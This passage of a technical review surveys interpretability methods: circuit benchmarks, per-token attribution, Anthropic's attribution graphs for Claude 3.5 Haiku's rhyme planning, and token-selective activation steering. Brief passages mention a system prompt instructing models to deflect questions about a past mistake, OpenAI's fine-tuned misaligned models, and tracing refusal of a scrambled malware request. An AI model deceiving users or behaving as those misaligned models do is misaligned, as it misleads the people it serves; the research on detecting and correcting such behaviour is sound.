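| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patch of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
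| Plain gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Blending the inputs gave the best results on average over all tasks and both measures. The gain was large for Qwen on the indirect-object task, but there was no gain for Llama on the science questions, where blending activations did considerably worse than the plain gradient.

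Surprisingly, circuits built from real patches were far worse than the gradient-based ones in Qwen, even though real patches give the exact effect of each connection. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, ranking by real patches was even worse than random at identifying the right connections. Mueller and colleagues offer two reasons. Real patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of single patches may not predict the effect of ablating many connections together. The results don't show how much each reason contributes, but if the second matters, even exact per-token effects wouldn't be enough to choose a good set of tokens.

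A more basic limitation is that the benchmark's circuits consist of heads, MLPs and connections with no token positions, so a method can top the ranking without identifying a single token correctly. The published comparisons that do keep positions, by Kramár and colleagues and by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, cover fewer tasks.

Later entries to the circuit track have the same limitation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from three gradient methods and a slower method that learns which connections to remove. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this combined method scored 2.43 on the benchmark's other measure, which rewards connections that help the model answer correctly, compared with 1.85 for integrated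 gradients.

Another team noticed that a connection's score could be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others. They recalculated the scores on many random samples of the data and dropped connections whose sign was unstable. The resulting circuits were among the closest to the full model on several tasks, but on the colour questions in Llama the gap from the full model rose to 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the plain gradient. An unstable sign could be noise, or the connection could have opposite effects at different tokens, with the balance shifting from prompt to prompt, but we can't tell which from scores without positions.

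MIB's separate track for causal variables does require entrants to specify the token position where the model stores some quantity, such as the answer to a colour question. The benchmark tests this location by swapping in the activation from another prompt. The baselines tried a few hand-picked tokens, including the last one and the letter of the correct answer. In Gemma 2, swapping the whole residual-stream vector at the best of these tokens changed the answer as predicted in every case at the best layer, but in only 61% of cases on average over layers. These results test locations that were chosen without gradients.

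### The influence of a word

Another group of methods identifies which words in the prompt influenced the output, rather than which activations did, although both kinds of method produce a list of token positions. In the sentence about John and Mary, a method that scores words would correctly identify the second "John", but the patching results showed that this is the wrong place to steer in layer 10.

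*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a word's influence as the change in the answer's probability when the word is removed. Measuring this for one answer takes dozens of forward passes with different words removed. The paper's method, AT2, learns to predict the results from the model's attention weights, which are already available once the model has written its answer.

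Averaging the attention weights over all heads is unreliable, since many heads attend to tokens irrelevant to the answer. AT2 therefore learns one coefficient for each head. Suppose two heads have coefficients of 2 and 0.1. Token A gets attention weights of 0.5 and 0.1 from them, and token B gets 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average ranks B first, with 0.45 against 0.3. Weighting by the learned coefficients ranks A first, with 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.01 against 0.28.

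To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 copies of each of 2,000 examples and removed a random half of the tokens from each copy. This takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, but only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass. Methods that repeat the word removal for each answer need at least 32 forward passes per answer to do as well, so learning the coefficients saves compute overall after roughly 2,000 answers.

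In tests on two chat models and a reasoning model, AT2 was about as accurate as these slower methods and beat both average attention and a gradient baseline. It worked nearly as well after training on general instructions as after training on the task itself. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores also improved the models' answers to questions that depended on two passages among many irrelevant ones.

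The gradient baseline added up the absolute slopes at each token's input vector without multiplying them by any change in that vector, so it was not first-order attribution. Its poor performance is little evidence of how well first-order estimates work.

AT2 removes a word by stopping every head in every layer from attending to its position, which also cuts off everything the model has stored there. If a full stop holds a summary of the sentence before it, removing the full stop removes the summary as well. A high score at a punctuation mark could therefore be correct, even though the mark itself carries very little information. The score still doesn't identify the layer where the summary mattered.

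### Finding a password in a long prompt

It is hard to judge token scores without knowing which tokens matter. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses prompts where this is known. (This is Yihua Zhang's team at Michigan State University, not the group that used the gradients of the weights.) The team hid an invented password in a long passage of unrelated text and asked for it at the end. Only the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question should matter, so they measured the share of each method's total score that fell on those parts.

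All six existing methods in the team's main comparison, including AT2, gave most of the score to irrelevant text, and the share on the relevant parts fell as the text grew. But that share also falls when there is more irrelevant text. The relevant parts make up 7.5% of a 1,000-token prompt and less than 2% of a 4,000-token one. Dividing the average score of a relevant token by the average score of an irrelevant one corrects for this. The table gives this ratio for Llama 2 7B, with the team's own method in the last row.

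| Method | Share on relevant text, 1,000 tokens | Share, 4,000 tokens | Score ratio, 1,000 tokens | Score ratio, 4,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

By this measure, gradient times input fails at 4,000 tokens, where it scores relevant words slightly lower than irrelevant ones. AT2 doesn't get worse, and scores a relevant token more than three times as high as an irrelevant one at both lengths. Its share falls because thousands of small scores add up. Someone who wants to act on the ten highest-scoring tokens needs a good ranking at the top, which the share doesn't measure.

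Zhang and colleagues' alternative, attention bias optimisation, adds an adjustable number to each token's attention score, using the same number in every head and layer. An optimiser then tunes these numbers to make the model's answer as likely as possible, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. Each token's final number is its attribution.

The idea came from a real intervention in which the team put three contradictory passwords into one prompt. The model answered with the first, but raising the attention scores for the second increased its probability from about 14% to about 40% and changed the model's answer. The method therefore finds tokens that would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more. These may not be the tokens that made it likely in the first place, just as adding a feature at a token can have a large effect even when removing it has none.

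Attention bias optimisation also did well when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and had Qwen3-14B answer multiple-choice questions about what was left. With half the tokens deleted, the methods hardly differed. Accuracy was 81.7% with attention bias optimisation, 81.2% with AT2 and 79.3% with gradient times input. Attribution quality mattered much more when only 5% of the tokens remained, with accuracy at 51.2%, 36.2% and 9.8% respectively.

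This accuracy requires running the optimisation again for every answer, and Zhang and colleagues report that the scores vary from run to run. Because each token has one score for all layers, they also don't show at which layer to intervene.

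## Attribution graphs with a separate node for each token

Anthropic's circuit tracing keeps the layer and token of every feature that contributed to an output, and never averages over positions. A feature active at three tokens appears three times in the graph, each time with its own connections.

### The forerunner in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used an earlier, simpler method in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and calculated a per-token attribution for each active feature (Anthropic's word for a latent). This attribution estimated how much the difference between the logits of two possible next words would change if the feature were set to zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead estimated the effect of setting the feature to its average.

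One prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", with "Sacramento" as the right answer and "Albany" as the alternative. The five features with the largest measured effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Selecting the most active features would have missed most of these, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the California feature had little effect.

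On the Kobe Bryant prompt and another about a man's feelings, Templeton and colleagues also set each active feature to zero at the token where it was active, one at a time, and measured the change in the output. Attributions had a correlation of about 0.81 with these measured effects, compared with 0.12 for activations. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were among the ten with the largest measured effects, compared with three of the ten most active features.

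This directly supports per-token attribution of SAE features in a large model, but the evidence comes from two short prompts, and the researchers describe the Kobe Bryant example as somewhat cherry-picked. Their steering experiments also fixed a feature's value at every token, so they didn't use the positions.

### A copy of the model built from features

Attributions at one layer don't show which earlier features activated a feature or which later ones it acted through. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) fills in these steps by building a replacement model, which substitutes interpretable features for the MLPs.

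The features come from a transcoder, which, unlike an SAE, predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In the cross-layer version that Anthropic uses, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each feature reads and writes at the same token, so only the original attention heads move information between tokens. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024, the largest transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

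For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a local version for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the features' output. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps at their values on that prompt. The local version then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

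Freezing makes the effect of one feature on another linear. Suppose a feature at token 3 has an activation of 2, and a head at token 8 puts a weight of 0.5 on token 3. With a weight of 1, each unit of the feature's activation would add 1.2 to the input of a later feature at token 8. With a weight of 0.5, each unit adds 0.6, so the feature adds 1.2 in total. Doubling its activation to 4 would raise the total to exactly 2.4. In the real model, the higher activation might also change the attention weight or the divisor, and the effect would then no longer be proportional to the activation.

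The general formula for the connection from a source *s* to a target *t* is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and *w* adds up every route from source to target through attention heads and the residual stream, except those that pass through other features. In the example *w* is 0.6. All the connections into a target, including those from error terms and from the prompt's input vectors, add up to its input, apart from any constant bias. The feature is active if this input exceeds a threshold.

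A node has to be one feature at one token because otherwise the weight *w* would have no single value. The weight depends on how strongly token 8 attends to token 3, so the same two features can have a strong connection between those tokens and none between tokens 4 and 8.

Giving each token its own node takes more compute, because a full graph needs a backward pass for every target node. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds such graphs but limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features.

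Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They ignore the sign of each connection's weight and scale the weights entering each node so that they sum to one. To score a feature's influence, they multiply the weights along each path from it to the output and add the results. If a feature supplies 60% of the input to a second feature, which supplies 50% of the output's input, that path counts for 0.3. A direct connection of 0.1 would bring the total to 0.4. Paths of opposite sign can't cancel in this score, but it doesn't show whether a feature helped or hindered the output. The default pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

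A graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, because two models can give the same output by different means. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model, compared the effects on later features with the graph's influence scores, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and got much worse over many layers.

### Where Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

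The clearest result about a single token comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers traced back from "rabbit" and found important features on the newline token between the two lines. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for the rhyming sound. These activated features on the newline for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before Haiku had written any of the second line. The candidate word features then fed into features at the end of the second line that promote saying "rabbit".

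To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They made the same change at one token after another and measured the probabilities of different final words. Only the change at the newline had an effect. The OpenAI experiments lack this comparison between tokens.

The features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". Suppressing "rabbit" at the newline changed these words to ones that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For instance, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

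However, the evidence for the location is narrower than one might infer from the 70% figure. Lindsey and colleagues show the token-by-token comparison for one poem, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not have planned ahead.

### The same task in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that the Haiku evidence consists of a few persuasive examples that outsiders can't reproduce because the model is closed. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a much simpler intervention. To get a steering vector, they subtracted the average activation for lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with another, and multiplied the result by 1.5. They added this vector at a single token, either the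 last word of the first line or the newline.

Steering at the last word consistently changed the rhyme and often changed the words before it. For example, Gemma 2 9B's line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at a single token can therefore redirect a whole line in models far smaller than Haiku.

But it isn't always the same token. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced the residual stream at one layer and token with its value from a prompt with a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word worked in early layers and stopped working around layer 30. Patching the newline then became effective, with the model switching rhymes most often, 63% of the time, at layer 33. The information moves from one token to the other, as it does in the sentence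 about John and Mary. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word worked at every layer and patching the newline had almost no effect.

Yet simple linear classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from the newline token in all three models. Qwen and Llama apparently don't use that information at the newline. A researcher who copied the intervention site from Haiku, or chose it because the rhyme could be predicted there, would steer those two models at the wrong token.

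The 63% comes from five pairs of prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also traced the move in Gemma to five attention heads. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads at the newline had almost no effect, but replacing all five switched the rhyme in 46% of completions. Tests of single heads had found nothing, so this is another case in which separate effects poorly predict the joint effect.

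### What the graphs leave out

Frozen attention shows what a head moved between two tokens but not why it attended from one to the other. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt".

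This can lead to the wrong intervention. In another prompt, Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from three options, and the graph traced its answer "B" to the letter B in the list. Features for a correct answer were active at "1945", but they worked by directing attention to the right option, so their effect didn't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, so those experiments can't reveal such an effect either.

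The error terms hide other steps. They appear in the graph as nodes with a layer and a token, but they have no interpretation and no incoming connections, so nothing can be traced back past them. In one example, a user asked Haiku to write malware, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features at the start of the reply.

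A graph also normally includes only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why Haiku answered, a reader has to know that the "unable to answer" features were inactive, which the default graph doesn't show. As in the four-token example, a feature with no attribution at a token could still have a large effect if someone added it there.

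Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Explaining where attention goes

Four months later, Anthropic published its first answer to the problem of frozen attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. This works because the score is the product of the query and the key, and each of those is approximately a sum of features. If the weight for a pair is 0.5, a query-side feature with activation 2 and a key-side feature with activation 3 together add 3 to the score.

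For the prompt about Aunt Sally, important heads paired query-side and key-side features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers reduced this feature at "Sally", but only where those heads used it to calculate attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts doing so. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads.

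In the multiple-choice prompt, the heads responded to correct-answer features on the tokens of the "1945" option. Suppressing those features there and adding them to another option's tokens confirmed that they control Haiku's choice. The intervention covered a short span of tokens and used opposite signs on the two options, which a single vector added at every token couldn't do.

The method also has drawbacks. To credit each head separately, Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs, one at every layer, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. They also explain each token's attention score separately, so a researcher still has to check the other positions by hand to see which tokens competed for the head's attention.

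Anthropic has since built these attributions into HeadVis, an attention-head viewer on its Transformer Circuits Thread. HeadVis calculates them on demand for any pair of tokens. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for interpretable components of the query and key vectors without starting from SAE features.

Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) retrained GPT-2 to use as few connections between tokens as possible without losing much accuracy. Only 0.22% of the possible attention connections remained active, while the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. Circuits in the retrained models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. This makes it much easier to see which token supplied a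 piece of information, but the retrained model may not get it from the same token as the original did.

### Combining graphs from several prompts

Each graph describes one prompt, so combining several graphs brings back the problem of matching their tokens. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem when a feature affects a later feature at the same token through the residual stream. The weight of such a connection is the same in every text, so they can average its strength over many texts without matching their tokens. The average leaves out connections through attention, which don't have a fixed weight.

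*Circuit-Diff* (2026) includes them but discards token positions. It uses several phrasings of the same fact, and their tokens don't line up, so it sums each feature's scores over all positions in a phrasing. It then combines these totals across phrasings in two ways, one that favours features that recur and one that favours features with a strong effect in any one phrasing. A feature with a total of 1 in each of four phrasings gets 1 on both measures. A feature with a total of 4 in one phrasing and 0 in the other three gets 0.25 on the first measure and 2 on the second.

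*Circuit-Diff* discards features whose direction of change differs between phrasings, which guards against cancellation across them. But it determines the direction within each phrasing by summing over positions, so a feature that changes by +3 at one token and −2 at another counts as an increase. The result shows which features matter for a fact regardless of phrasing, but not at which tokens they matter.

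*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) instead adds up the connections between all the features at one token and all those at another, which gives a graph of tokens. The graph shows the route that information took through the prompt but not the features involved, so someone who wanted to steer the model would know which token to intervene on but not which direction to add.

People reading a graph by hand usually combine nodes more selectively, grouping features that play the same role, such as three features that all respond to "Digital" in an acronym. They can also keep groups at different tokens separate. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates this grouping by comparing how features respond to related prompts with varied wording. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model do the grouping, but its method ignores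 each feature's layer and token position, which the paper lists as a weakness.

Haklay and colleagues' schemas would allow a middle option, with one total for each feature in each labelled part of the prompt. For couplets, the parts could be the last word of the first line, the newline and the second line. These totals would preserve the difference between Gemma and Qwen, which a total over the whole prompt would hide.

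## Steering every token compared with steering some of them

In the rhyme experiments, researchers had to test each model to find the token where an intervention worked. Steering every token in a chosen range makes this search unnecessary, because it covers any token in that range where the feature has an effect. The researcher still needs a direction, a layer and a strength. This method also works for text the model hasn't written yet, when nobody can list the tokens where a feature will matter. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes steering at every generated token as standard practice.

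Steering at every position also covers all the tokens that went into a latent's averaged attribution. It suits features without a precise location, such as a sarcastic tone, and makes latents easier to compare because it treats all tokens alike.

The drawback is that the vector also shifts activations at tokens that didn't need it, which can make the writing worse.

### The range affects the usable strength

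"Every token" can mean every token of the prompt, the reply, or both. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested these ranges, as well as steering only at the last prompt token. They mainly studied why steering works on some prompts and fails on others, but they needed a maximum strength for each range, so they used the lowest strength at which most outputs began to turn into nonsense. Strength is the number by which they multiplied the steering vector, the average difference between activations for texts with and without a concept.

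| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

Steering only the last prompt token can be 10 to 16 times as strong as steering the whole prompt before the model breaks. The total amount added doesn't seem to explain this, because steering all the output tokens, up to 32 of them, had the same limit as steering that one prompt token. Some prompt tokens may be especially sensitive to steering. Eshraghi and colleagues cite evidence that the first few tokens of a text have an unusually large influence on the rest, and steering the whole prompt includes them.

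These limits are round numbers that Gao and colleagues used to set up other experiments, and they show when steering breaks the output, not when it works best. Still, they suggest that using the same strength on all tokens and on one token can mislead anyone trying to locate an effect. Suppose a vector changes Gemma's answers at strength 3 on all tokens. Steering only the last prompt token at strength 3 might do nothing, simply because 3 is a small push for a single token. A fair test would have to try much higher strengths on that token.

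Leaving the prompt unsteered can also greatly weaken the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a malicious system prompt, such as an instruction to deflect questions about a past mistake. They then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. For each range of tokens, they looked for the layer and strength that worked best while keeping the text reasonably coherent. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for a fixed vector.

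| | Llama 3.3 70B, honesty | Llama 3.3 70B, compassion | Qwen3.6 27B, honesty | Qwen3.6 27B, compassion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
| Steering response tokens only | 38 | 62 | 45 | 60 |
| Steering all tokens | 75 | 78 | 80 | 71 |
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | 94 | 83 |

In Llama, steering all tokens closed about three quarters of the honesty gap between the malicious and good prompts, while steering only the response tokens closed a fifth. Coherence was slightly lower with all tokens steered, at 89 compared with 91. The difference was larger for compassion, at 87 compared with 93.

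Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the reply begins. This makes sense, because every token of the reply can attend to the instruction. They didn't try steering only the prompt, which would have tested the idea more directly. In OpenAI's misaligned models, the behaviour came from fine-tuning, not from an instruction in the prompt, so not steering the prompt might weaken the effect less.

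### A coin flip for each token

Eshraghi and colleagues asked how much of the effect remains if the model is steered at only some of the tokens it generates. The simplest way to choose the tokens is at random:

h̃ₜ = hₜ + mₜ α v

Here hₜ is the residual stream at token *t* in one middle layer, *v* is a direction of length 1, and α is the strength. The gate mₜ is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, drawn independently for each token. Setting *p* to 1 gives ordinary steering. To build *v*, the researchers summed the directions of the ten SAE latents whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the behaviour. They did not use attribution to choose the latents.

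The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on two kinds of task. In one, the models continued toxic prompts, and steering was meant to make the continuations less toxic. In the other, the models continued neutral comments, and steering was meant to add fear or sadness. Classifiers scored the results. The researchers chose α for steering at every token and kept it fixed as they lowered *p*.

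In Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction. The emotions needed more, with over 75% of the full effect by *p* = 0.7. The figures for Gemma show the difference between the tasks more clearly:

| Share of tokens actually steered | Fall in toxicity | Rise in probability of fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
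| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering about half of the tokens gives 90% of the toxicity reduction that steering 87% of them does, but only 43% of the rise in fear. Steering 11% of the tokens gives 46% of the toxicity reduction and 5% of the rise in fear. So most of the steering is redundant for toxicity, at least at this strength, but for fear each further token adds at least as much as the earlier ones. This may be because turning a neutral comment into a fearful one takes a sustained change of subject, whereas a few well-timed changes can keep a continuation from becoming toxic. The classifiers could also contribute to the difference, since their scores may not rise in proportion to the amount of fear in a text.

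Steering fewer tokens also made the text more fluent. For toxicity reduction in Gemma, repetition and perplexity both rose with the share of tokens steered. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower perplexity usually means more natural writing. All these runs included three corrections to limit the damage: restoring the activation vector's original length, keeping its projection on *v* between 0 and 40, and penalising repeated words. In a separate test, turning the corrections off raised perplexity from about 30 to about 82.

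Eshraghi and colleagues searched for the steering strength that had the largest effect on the fear task while keeping the text fluent. In both models, this strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell. The results in the table use the same strength for every share, so they probably understate what steering a few tokens can do.

Steering fewer tokens more strongly can have the same effect as steering more tokens weakly. Suppose a later attention head puts a weight of 0.1 on each of five tokens. Adding 1 unit of a direction to all five changes the head's attention-weighted sum of its inputs by 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 units. Adding 5 units to just one of them also changes it by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units. The two changes match only if the attention weights stay the same, and a large addition may change them. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives conditions under which strong steering at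 one position approximates weaker steering at several, but only for the output of attention, not for the whole model.

### Steering only the beginning

The coin flip treats early and late tokens alike. Eshraghi and colleagues also tried flipping one coin per text to decide whether to steer the opening tokens, using a window of 32 or 64 tokens. At the same *p*, this had a smaller effect than a separate flip for each token, but it also steered far fewer tokens. With a 32-token window and *p* = 0.5, 13% of all tokens received the vector. After accounting for this difference, neither method was consistently better.

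Their comparison averages over texts with and without steering, however. With *p* = 0.5, about half the texts received no steering and presumably didn't change, so the effect in the steered half must be about twice the average. That makes it possible to compare the two methods within a steered text:

| Gemma 2 2B | Share of tokens in a steered text | Fall in toxicity | Rise in probability of fear |
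| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 32 tokens | about 27% | about 0.21 | about 0.10 |
| Random tokens | 29% | 0.19 | 0.055 |

By this estimate, steering early tokens works about as well as steering random ones for reducing toxicity and nearly twice as well for producing fear. The fear figures have standard deviations of about 0.02 before doubling, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

The effects of early steering can last because later tokens attend to the steered positions, and because the words it changes become part of the text that the model continues. Zhu and Zhu steer only a short span starting at the last prompt token, sometimes just a single token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and harmed the models' general abilities less. It even worked when the steering was meant to change the format of a final answer that came after reasoning.

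The experiments varied both the steering strength and the number of tokens steered. A researcher who finds steering at every position too damaging can reduce its strength, but even compared with this weaker steering, short interventions often preserved more ability for the same amount of control.

### Two gates that choose by alignment

Choosing tokens by coin flip takes no account of what is happening at each token. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for choosing the tokens while keeping the direction, strength and budget fixed. Its two new rules depend on how far the model's current activation already points towards the desired behaviour, measured by the projection hₜ · u, where *u* is *v* when the aim is to produce a behaviour and −*v* when it is to suppress one.

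The first gate, contrastive feature projection (CFP), steers a token if

hₜ · u ≤ τ

with the threshold τ set so that the gate steers the right share of tokens on a separate set of texts. Suppose that the projections on *v* at four tokens are 8, 1, 3 and 6, and the threshold lets through half of them. If *v* is a fear direction and the aim is to add fear, the gate steers the tokens with 1 and 3, where there is little fear so far. If *v* is a toxicity direction and the aim is to remove toxicity, the signs flip to −8, −1, −3 and −6, and the gate steers the tokens that had 8 and 6. It therefore suppresses a feature where the feature is active and adds one where it isn't.

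This gate looks only at the current token, so it can't distinguish a brief dip from a long stretch of unwanted text. The second gate, closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering (CLABS), adds a short memory. It first puts the projection on a standard scale, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ on the separate texts, and calculates how far it falls short of a target s*:

eₜ = s* − (hₜ · u − μ)/σ

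Then it updates a running average of these shortfalls and sets the probability of steering:

ēₜ = (1 − β)ēₜ₋₁ + βeₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κₚeₜ + κᵢēₜ, limited to between 0 and 1

The experiments use s* = 0.75, κₚ = 1, κᵢ = 0.2 and β = 0.2, and this value of β makes the memory about five tokens long. The researchers adjust p₀ to meet the budget. Suppose p₀ is −0.4 and the current shortfall is 0.5. If the running average was 0 before this token, it rises to 0.1 and the probability of steering is −0.4 + 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.12. If the text has been off target for a while and the average was 1.5, it falls to 1.3 and the probability is three times as high, at −0.4 + 0.5 + 0.26 = 0.36.

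A rule like this could overshoot, with each correction causing the next error. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that it settles under certain conditions, assuming that the model responds linearly to steering and the probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. The second assumption looks doubtful with these settings. A change of one standard deviation in the projection moves the probability by more than 1, so if the projections follow a bell curve, more than half the tokens would have a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The proof is therefore weak evidence for the gate, and the experiments matter more.

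### Results at equal budgets

The comparison included four other gates. One was the coin flip. The second steered tokens where the model's uncertainty about the next word was high, and the third steered tokens where that uncertainty had just risen. The fourth steered tokens whose activations the SAE could rebuild accurately. The researchers set all of them to the same budget, and each steered a share of tokens within four percentage points of it.

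On both models and all three targets, CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour more than any other gate at the same budget. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of the coin flip and the uncertainty gates. The differences shrank as the budget grew, because at large budgets every gate steers nearly every token. When CLABS steered about half the tokens, it reached 89–92% of the full effect on the emotion targets.

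The researchers tested how steering affects ordinary answers by applying the toxicity-reduction vector while Gemma followed instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. Two other models judged each steered answer against the unsteered one. A win rate above 50% means the judge chose the steered answer more often.

| Tokens steered | Share | Perplexity | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
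| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 23.0 | | |
| Random | 50% | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Rising uncertainty | 50% | 29.4 | 50.8% | 55.0% |
| High uncertainty | 50% | 28.1 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Accurate SAE reconstruction | 50% | 27.0 | 53.4% | 54.7% |
| Lowest alignment (CFP) | 50% | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Alignment with memory (CLABS) | 50% | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| All | 100% | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |

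Steering a random half of the tokens raised perplexity by 7.2, while CLABS raised it by 0.9. The win rates are harder to interpret than the perplexity, because it isn't obvious why steering against toxicity would improve answers to everyday requests.

The reported shares of steered tokens come from the toxicity and emotion prompts. If the researchers used the same thresholds for AlpacaEval, where the toxicity feature is presumably less active, CFP and CLABS could have steered fewer than half the tokens there, which alone would keep perplexity low. Fear steering is a useful check because its gates steer where the feature is absent, so everyday requests shouldn't make them steer less. With fear steering at a nominal half of the tokens, perplexity was 25.4 for CLABS, 27.1 for CFP and 33.1 for the coin flip, compared with 48.6 when steering every token. The gates' advantage in fluency therefore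 seems real. However, none of them kept the answers as helpful as before, since both judges preferred the unsteered answers under every gate at this budget.

The size of the change varies along with the choice of tokens, because the corrections keep the projection on *v* between 0 and 40 at every steered token. Suppressing toxicity in Gemma subtracts 35, which would move a token with a projection of 10 to −25, but the limit stops it at 0, so it changes by only 10 before the correction for length. When adding fear with a strength of 30, a token already at 25 stops at 40 and changes by only 15. In both cases the limit reduces the change most at tokens already close to the desired projection, which CFP and CLABS tend to avoid. Part of the coin flip's disadvantage may therefore come from choosing more tokens where the change is smaller.

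### Tokens differ, but many can replace each other

The gates chose which tokens to steer better than a coin flip did, which shows that tokens differ in how they respond to steering. But many tokens can replace each other, since steering a random half of them kept most of the toxicity reduction in both models.

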